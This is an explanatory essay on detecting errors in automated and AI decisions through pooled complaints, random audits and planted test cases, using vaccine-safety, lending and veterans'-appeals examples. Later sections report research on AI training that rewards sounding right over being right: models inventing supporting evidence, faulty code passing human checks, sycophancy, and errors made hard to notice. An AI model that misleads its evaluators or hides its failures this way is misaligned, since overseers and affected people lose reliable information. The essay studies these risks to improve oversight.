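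A young man with myocarditis can't show that he would have stayed healthy without the vaccine, just as Carla, the refused loan applicant, can't show that she would have repaid. But if the expected rate is right, about 97% of the cases in his group would not have happened without the vaccine, so his very probably wouldn't have either. For Carla, the equivalent figure was only about 30%.

The reports were also unusually easy to verify. Of 1,991 reports of myocarditis, 1,626 met the CDC's definition, 208 did not, and the rest lacked enough information to tell. Nearly all the patients under 30 whose records the researchers could examine had a blood test showing heart damage. Reviewers of a refused loan have no comparable way to check whether the refusal was a mistake.

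### Which groups complain more than expected?

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed a test to look for such groups as reports arrive, with both medicines and automated decisions in mind. The test needs each group's share of everyone the system affects and its share of the reports. For example, a group might make up 20% of a bank's applicants but send 35% of the reports, which is 1.75 times its expected share.

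Either the bank harms this group more often, or its members report more readily. The two explanations multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of applicants = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. Unfounded reports count too, so relative reporting is high for a group that often complains about correct decisions. If we assume no group over-reports by more than 25%, relative reporting is at most 1.25 and relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means the bank harms this group at least 40% more often than average.

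Nobody can check the 25% from the reports alone, and it becomes harder to defend as errors become rarer. Suppose software is equally accurate for everyone, and one group makes up a tenth of the people it refuses. That group complains about 4% of correct refusals and everyone else about 2%, while both complain about 20% of wrong ones. With an error rate of 10%, the group's share of complaints is 1.4 times its share of refusals. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is 1.8 times, because almost every complaint is about a correct refusal. Anyone who still assumed 25% would wrongly conclude that the software harmed this group much more than average.

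If the bank compares shares after every report and stops as soon as one looks high, it will probably raise a false alarm eventually, because each check is another opportunity for a share to look high by chance. One version of the test avoids this problem by treating the reports as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets on whether each new report will come from a particular group. The odds would be fair if the group's share were exactly at the threshold that the researchers had chosen, such as twice its expected share. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £290 is at most 1 in 290.

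The test runs one such gambler for each group and flags a group when its gambler reaches £290. With 29 groups, the chance of ever flagging one by luck is at most 29 in 290, or 10%, however long the test runs. The other two versions count each group's reports and flag the group when the count exceeds the threshold by more than a margin that allows for chance. One uses a strict margin, and the other uses a smaller, approximate margin that is fully reliable only after many reports.

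### What the test found in real reports

Dai and colleagues ran all three versions on the myocarditis reports in VAERS, in the order in which they had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports:

| Threshold | Approximate count | Strict count | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the expected share | 34 (22 February 2021) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
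| 2.5 times | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3 times | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May or early June, after 241 to 612 reports. Regulators had authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds only in May.

This is impressively fast, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In 2021, doctors suspected it only after seeing individual cases. Even without a vaccine, young men also get myocarditis more often than most people. Oster and colleagues used normal rates of 1.8 per million for men aged 18 to 24, 0.6 for men in their thirties and 0.4 for women aged 18 to 24. Young men might therefore have been over-represented even if the vaccine had been harmless. The test found the right group, but the comparison with normal rates is much better evidence that the vaccine was the cause.

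For mortgages, Dai and colleagues had no complaints to analyse, so they simulated them from real 2019 applications to three of the largest American lenders. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had low debts relative to income. They formed 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about who complains. The table gives the average number of complaints before the betting version flagged a group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets:

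| Threshold | Harmed people complain most | Everyone refused complains | Harmed people complain least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the expected share | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 times | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 times | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 times | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In the first column, 90% of refused applicants with low debts complained, falling to 10% of those with the heaviest debts. In the last column, the percentages were reversed. Even then, the betting version flagged groups that did face a higher risk. The approximate version was faster but less dependable. In one setting, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, although it did considerably better at the thresholds on either side.

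In the simulation, at least a tenth of people in every debt category complained, far more than many real systems can expect. If only 2% of refused applicants complained, it would take about 820,000 refusals to produce 16,425 complaints. Low debts don't prove that a refusal was wrong, since the applicant may have missed payments in the past. So the results show that pooled complaints can reveal unequal refusals, but the lender may still have an explanation for them.

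### Why small excesses take so long to find

The number of complaints needed rises steeply as a group's share of the reports approaches the threshold. Dai and colleagues prove that, for the strict count, this number grows at most roughly in proportion to one divided by the square of the gap, because a real excess grows in proportion to the number of reports while chance variation grows only with its square root. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and the threshold is 12% of reports. If the group sends 16% of reports, the gap is 4 percentage points. At 14%, the gap is half as large and the test needs about four times as many reports. At 13%, it needs about 16 times as many as at 16%. If two groups have the same relative excess, the test takes longer to flag the smaller one.

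A more accurate AI system can shrink the gap without becoming fairer. Suppose the bank's software improves until it is wrong about 1% of self-employed applicants and 0.1% of the others. The self-employed are still ten times as likely to suffer an error. But they now make 218 of 2,034 complaints (10.7%), only about 15 more than expected, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The bank would need about 75 times as many complaints as before for equally strong evidence.

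Unfounded complaints hide the problem because their number has hardly changed. The bank can reveal it by reviewing a sample of complaints instead of only counting them. If it checks 200 from each group, it should find about 18 justified complaints among the self-employed and two among the others, which makes the tenfold difference visible again. Reviewers must be able to recognise an error, but they can miss half of the justified complaints and still see the pattern, as long as they are equally strict with both groups and uphold very few unfounded complaints.

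### Who would collect reports about AI?

Dai and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems through what they call aggregated individual reporting. People who use or are affected by a particular system report bad experiences. An administrator pools the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts if they reveal a problem. The researchers know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so nobody can use them to work out how often one system fails a particular group.

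*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also supports pooling reports from developers and users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments know less than companies about what goes wrong after release, and that a reporting system would narrow the gap. How far it did so would depend partly on who ran it:

| Administrator | Example | What it can do | Main weakness |
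|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Match reports to updates and undo a bad one | It can ignore or hide the results |
| An organisation that uses the system | A hospital collects doctors' reports about note-taking software | Warn its staff and press the supplier for changes | It can't correct the software itself |
| An outside body | A charity collects reports about a bank's lending software | Use publicity or the courts | It sees little except the reports and may run out of money |

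The scheme's administrator has to decide who can report, how they will hear about the scheme, and what information they must give. If someone reports only that "the AI was wrong", the report can add to a total, but it can't show that the errors affect self-employed people or involve a particular drug. The administrator also needs to allow for differences in reporting habits, and should know what result would lead to action.

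Collecting complaints without such a plan can waste them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to companies one by one. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. VAERS, by contrast, has staff who look for patterns and can order further studies.

Outsiders have had some success with narrower projects. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to record YouTube videos that they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything in response to the findings. FairFare, which pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records, helped drivers to organise and contributed to legislation.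 Other projects have disappeared, including UberCheats, a browser extension that had won praise.

### What pooled complaints can miss

If software becomes twice as likely to make a mistake about everybody, each group's share of the complaints may stay the same, and a test that compares groups will find nothing. Dai and colleagues suggest that the groups don't have to be demographic, and that regulators could compare batches of a medicine. An AI company could likewise compare versions of its model. Users caught the fault in GPT-4o partly because they remembered the previous version. But if a model has made the same mistake about everyone since its release, there is no better version to compare it with.

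Pooling complaints doesn't help with isolated errors either. If a bank puts somebody else's court record in one applicant's file and mistypes another's income, both complaints are justified, but they show no common pattern, so someone still has to check each file.

Other errors affect people who share a characteristic that nobody records. If software can't match hyphenated surnames to tax records, a clear excess will appear only if someone counts the reports from people with hyphenated surnames. Testing 29,000 groups instead of 29 would mean each gambler had to reach £290,000 instead of £290. Because winnings grow by multiplication, this would take only a little over twice as many reports if the excess were the same. Getting the information is harder, because complainants would have to supply it and the administrator would need to know how common each characteristic is among everyone affected.

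Often only the company knows each group's share of the people affected. If a charity believes that 10% of a bank's refused applicants are self-employed when the true figure is 16%, it will mistake 16% of complaints coming from self-employed people for an excess. Dai and colleagues say that administrators can estimate the shares and update them. That is reasonable for vaccines, because public agencies track who receives them, but less reassuring for a bank that refuses to say whom it rejects. The charity could instead compare complaints about that bank with complaints about other banks, much as VAERS analysts compare vaccines. This would fail if the other banks used the same software, since they would all make the same mistakes.

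Reporting rates can also vary widely between types of harm and change over time. Shimabukuro and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which VAERS received reports of 68% of the polio cases caused by an oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of the rashes that followed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* warns that public attention may have increased reporting during the COVID-19 campaign. In South Korea, reports of two disorders after HPV vaccination rose sharply, but regulators who investigated found little evidence of a link, according to *Change Point Analysis for Detecting Vaccine Safety Signals*.

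The United States may soon provide another example, because its health department announced in October 2026 that it would pay doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The payments may bring in real cases that doctors would not have reported before, but a rise in reports will no longer be good evidence that side effects have become more common.

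A change in reporting that affects every group equally doesn't alter each group's share of complaints, so the test by Dai and colleagues still works. Uneven changes are more dangerous. If chatbots make complaining easier mainly for people with limited English, that group's share of complaints will rise even if the bank treats them no worse than before. Publishing a warning about a group can also encourage more of its members to report, which makes the warning seem better supported than it was. And someone who wants to damage a company can now have AI write thousands of different complaints. Checking a sample of reports from each group would expose many of these distortions, but only if the facts behind the reports can be verified.

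Harms that nobody notices produce no complaints to pool. If one group is less likely to recognise errors, it will report a smaller share of them, and other groups will look worse treated by comparison. For example, a count of the Apple Card complaints could have identified the wrong group as worse treated, because few complaints came from people used to being refused.

An administrator can avoid some of this by asking people for results instead of waiting for complaints. FairFare's drivers didn't have to know that they were underpaid, because the tool could compare their pay with other drivers'. Asking for results could also work for the back-pain patients whom an AI system sends to physiotherapy. If physiotherapy is right for all of them, 40% will still be in pain after a year. If 10% should have had surgery, the figure will be 45%, and results from about 400 patients would probably be enough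 to notice the difference. If only 1% should have had surgery, the figure will be 40.5%, and the hospital would need results from about 40,000 patients. The hospital would also have to know that 40% is normal, which it could not learn from this system's patients alone.

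## Does a falling number of complaints mean fewer errors?

Suppose a bank's software makes a million decisions a year, and complaints fall from 38,000 one year to 21,800 the next. The software may have improved, or customers may have stopped noticing its errors. If people complain about 2% of correct decisions, as in the earlier million-decision example, both explanations fit:

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Complaints about wrong decisions | Complaints about correct decisions | All complaints | Errors in 2,000 random decisions |
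|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 10% | 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 38,000 | About 200 |
| **Second year, if the software improved** | 1% | 20% | 2,000 | 19,800 | 21,800 | About 20 |
| **Second year, if customers noticed less** | 10% | 3.8% | 3,800 | 18,000 | 21,800 | About 200 |

The number of complaints per decision is *et* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The bank knows only the total, so it has one equation for three unknown rates.

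Reviewing every complaint perfectly would help, because the bank could then tell whether 2,000 or 3,800 were justified. But it would learn only the product *et*. An error rate of 10%, a catch rate of 2% and an *f* of 2.2% would also produce 2,000 justified complaints and 19,800 unfounded ones, so the bank could not distinguish this case from the improved software. Here, people complain about wrong decisions roughly as often as about correct ones, which is what we should expect if they can't tell which are which.

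A random audit avoids the problem because auditors pick decisions without regard to who complained. If they recognise errors reliably, they will find about 20 errors in 2,000 decisions if the software improved and about 200 if it didn't. The first number would rarely exceed 29 by chance, and the second would rarely fall below 174. The bank can also estimate the catch rate by dividing the number of justified complaints by the estimated number of errors.

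Counting successful appeals can mislead in the same way. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* describes what happened after the US attorney general sped up the Board of Immigration Appeals in 2002. At the worst point, board members had only 7 to 10 minutes for an average case. The board sent far fewer cases back to immigration judges, even as critics condemned the quality of those judges' decisions and appeals to the federal courts rose from 1,760 in 2001 to 12,349 in 2005. A count of only the cases the board sent back would have suggested that the judges were improving.

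### Errors that survive because nobody notices them

Research in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, gives a reason to expect the catch rate to fall as AI improves. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that trial and error works well only for goals that people can easily measure, and that machine learning will make trial and error far more powerful. A police force can count complaints and reported crimes, but not the crimes that nobody reports. At first, reducing complaints may mean better policing. Christiano expects that it will eventually mean hiding the force's failures and suppressing complaints. He expects people to correct these problems for a while, until the systems become too complex for them to do so.

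Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives a simpler example. A manager pays software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some faults, but they also remove the messages for others, so the software fails silently. Rewarding whatever reduces the messages is enough to cause this, even if nobody sets out to deceive the manager. Wentworth thinks that training AI on people's approval has the same effect, because it favours the kinds of mistakes people tend to overlook.

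This could distort complaint figures. Suppose software makes 1,000 errors. Customers can notice 500 of them and complain about 40% of those, which makes 200 complaints. The company then trains the software until customers can notice only 50 errors, and at the same complaint rate, complaints fall to 20. If the training corrected the other 450, then 550 errors remain, so complaints have fallen by 90% but errors by only 45%. If it only made them harder to notice, all 1,000 remain. Complaints fall to 20 in both cases, although customers are much better off in the first.

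One objection is that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and we have survived. Wentworth replies that twentieth-century technology was not powerful enough for hidden problems to wipe us out. That may explain our survival, but it doesn't show that AI systems will hide most of their errors.

The opposing view is that more capable systems mostly just make fewer errors. A wrong answer can fail any of the checks that a correct answer would pass. Errors that people notice and errors they miss often have the same causes, such as careless reading or missing knowledge, so a better model should make fewer of both. If it eliminated 90% of each, errors and complaints about them would both fall by 90%. Which view is closer to the truth depends partly on what training rewards, and researchers have tried to test this.

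### Does training teach models to be right or to sound right?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that would get high ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this made two small models more accurate or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

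Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often. On questions that the question-answering model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually ran.

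Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The automatic judge that scored the answers during training was not given the passages. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues corrected both faults and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

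The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test the new model's answers on people. Some of the evidence about programs may still hold. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if similar faults explained most of the effect with programs. The original researchers reply there that their judge was realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long source either.

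The rerun is good evidence that accuracy is rewarded when the model can find the answer and the judge can check it. The reply is more relevant to people who can't check the answer, such as someone refused a loan. Neither team tested the most important case for very capable AI, in which the model has all the information it needs and the judge doesn't.

Ordinary users are often in that judge's position. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, and say that this has already happened in real products. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, caused partly by users' ratings, was a mild example. Companies therefore can't assume that a fall in complaints means fewer errors, even though part of the fall probably does reflect a real improvement. To find out, they have to check decisions that nobody complained about.

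### Mashaw's case for quality control

In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that people were entitled to a hearing before they lost their welfare payments. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected to relying on hearings in a 1973 report and a 1974 article (described in Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, *The New Due Process*, 2026). He argued that hearings and appeals work for people who will fight for their claim, know the rules and can put together evidence, and that few claimants fitted that description. He concluded that benefits agencies should be responsible for finding errors themselves.

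The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, agreed with the report. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) recommended that agencies define what counts as an accurate, timely and fair decision, continuously measure their decisions against that definition, and use the results to improve. It said the statistics should separate different kinds of case and identify the office, or even the official, responsible.

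Quality control can also find decisions that wrongly favour the claimant, which never reach the courts because only the claimant can appeal. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* cites an estimate that disability benefits wrongly granted between 2005 and 2014 will eventually cost $72 billion. A random sample of all decisions would include wrongful grants as well as refusals.

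Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, asked how much checking was worth paying for. The average disability claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. But a payment to the wrong person transfers money rather than destroying it, so the gap between these figures overstates the case for more checking. Mashaw argued that the harm from an error depends on how clear the case was. Refusing a severely disabled person is a serious error, while a mistake about a borderline claimant does little harm and may be impossible to identify reliably. Reviewers could therefore reasonably concentrate on clear errors.

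*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* partly agrees with Mashaw. In 2015 the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, spent enough on the legal fees of claimants who won in court to employ about 240 more judges, or 18% of the total. With lighter caseloads, its judges might have avoided more errors than the courts corrected. But the article still defends appeals, because courts can use them to find recurring problems, such as a biased judge or a faulty guideline. Because courts are independent, they can press an agency to deal with a problem it would rather ignore, which the agency's own auditors may not be able to do.

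### Random reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, ran a programme much like the one Mashaw had proposed. It picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

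In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to find out whether the reviews helped. Because the Board had chosen the drafts at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have started with about the same share of errors, and the veterans in both groups should have been equally ready to appeal. Comparing appeals between the two groups is therefore much safer than comparing them between years. They found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The lawyers may still have corrected errors that veterans would not have appealed, including decisions that wrongly favoured the veterans, but reducing reversals was one of the programme's stated aims.

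Throughout this time, the Board reported that 94% of its decisions were accurate, according to Medical Xpress (2019). David Ames, a former head of the review office and one of the researchers, called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the accuracy target worked against correcting errors. Every error a reviewer recorded would have lowered the score. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, adds that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

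The Board's method of picking cases was sound, but the Board also decided what counted as an error, employed the people who looked for errors and published the results. This gave it a reason to prefer a lenient definition of error. An AI company that audited its own system would have the same reason. Ames and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires pressure from outside an agency as well as good management within it.

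The Board has since changed its checks. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Board examines a random sample of drafts each month and tracks what happens to its decisions in the veterans' court. The court results give it an outside figure to compare with its own. But it has not fully assessed what causes the most common errors.

A rise in complaints, like a fall, can have causes other than a change in the number of errors. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that the number of veterans waiting for a "higher-level review", a step before the Board, has doubled since President Trump took office. More mistakes may well be the cause, but the queue would also grow if officials decided more claims or reviewers worked more slowly.

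### When auditors know less than the system

Auditors of a very capable AI system will overlook some of its errors and object to some of its correct decisions. Suppose they check 2,000 decisions and wrongly object to 1% of the correct ones:

| True error rate | Share of errors that auditors recognise | Justified objections | Unjustified objections | All objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
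| 10% | 50% | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Auditors who recognise only half of the errors can still easily tell an error rate of 1% from one of 10%. But if nearly all the errors look fine to them too, as in the last row, they will object to about as few decisions as if the system made a tenth as many errors, so audit results will be as ambiguous as complaint totals.

Rare errors are hard to measure, even for auditors who never miss one. If they checked 2,000 decisions and found no errors, they could be reasonably confident only that the error rate was below about 0.15%. To be as confident that it was below 0.01%, they would have to check 30,000 decisions without finding an error.

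Auditors can be less expert than the decision-maker and still find errors. The Social Security Administration's judges see far more disability cases than the federal judges who hear appeals against them, but they spend only about two and a half hours on each. Federal judges have more time and staff. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that the agency's chief judge admitted that most of the decisions federal judges sent back didn't follow the agency's policy. In the same way, an auditor can check whether an AI system followed a written rule without being able to make the decision as well as the system does. More time won't help, though, if the auditor would need knowledge that only the system has.

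Checking the system's reasons can fail because of the same lack of knowledge. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching somebody make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which is right, even if he lets them argue. Auditors who can't follow an argument may judge it by appearances. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of cited sources.

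The appearance of an answer may tell people almost nothing about whether it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) studied an Apple language model that runs on users' own devices. A classifier that used only what users could see scored 0.55 at separating the model's confident errors from its confident correct answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence didn't help, because it averaged about 99%. Reasons are much more useful when they consist of facts that an auditor can look up. For example, a reviewer found that a letter in a benefit claim was about the claimant's sister.

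Waiting for outcomes takes less expertise, as Goldman's eclipse example showed, and auditors can look at the outcomes of people who never complained. But they may have to wait too long. In another of Wentworth's examples, leaded petrol made engines run better in tests, and its harm took decades to become clear. Auditors can never observe some outcomes, such as what a refused borrower would have done with the money. Christiano fears that automated systems could fail together in a crisis such as a war or natural disaster, and a random sample of decisions from ordinary years would give little warning of that.

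A third approach is to test the auditors by slipping in cases with known answers, as researchers did with mammograms that contained cancer. If *s* is the share of planted errors that auditors recognise and *w* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly object to, the bank can correct their results:

error rate = (share of decisions they object to − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

In the middle row of the table, auditors object to 118 of 2,000 decisions, or 5.9%. If tests show that *s* is 50% and *w* is 1%, the formula gives 4.9 ÷ 49, or 10%, which is the true error rate. The bank can therefore estimate the error rate correctly even though its auditors miss half of the errors. The known answers for the tests can come from people with more time. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, for example, readers without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the questions about passages.

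The correction works only if planted errors are as easy to recognise as real ones. Suppose auditors recognise half of the planted errors but only 5% of the system's own, as in the last row. They object to 1.4% of decisions, and the formula gives an error rate of about 0.8% when the true rate is 10%. If the formula is wrong, it will probably underestimate the error rate like this, because people can plant only errors they can think of.

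Auditors may also be good at catching one kind of error but miss another. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a small trial in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification without knowing that it contained three planted errors. All three noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a security flaw, and nobody fully identified a contradiction between two requirements. Three people are too few to give a reliable rate, but a single average for *s* would have hidden the fact that both psychologists missed the security flaw.

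Real errors that were discovered later make better tests than invented ones. For example, a hospital could collect scans that its AI system had cleared, but in which specialists could see a tumour once they knew where the patient's cancer had developed. It could mix these with ordinary scans and count how many the auditors recognised without that knowledge. The test would use mistakes the system had made, including some that nobody would have thought to plant. It would still leave out any kind of mistake that is never discovered.
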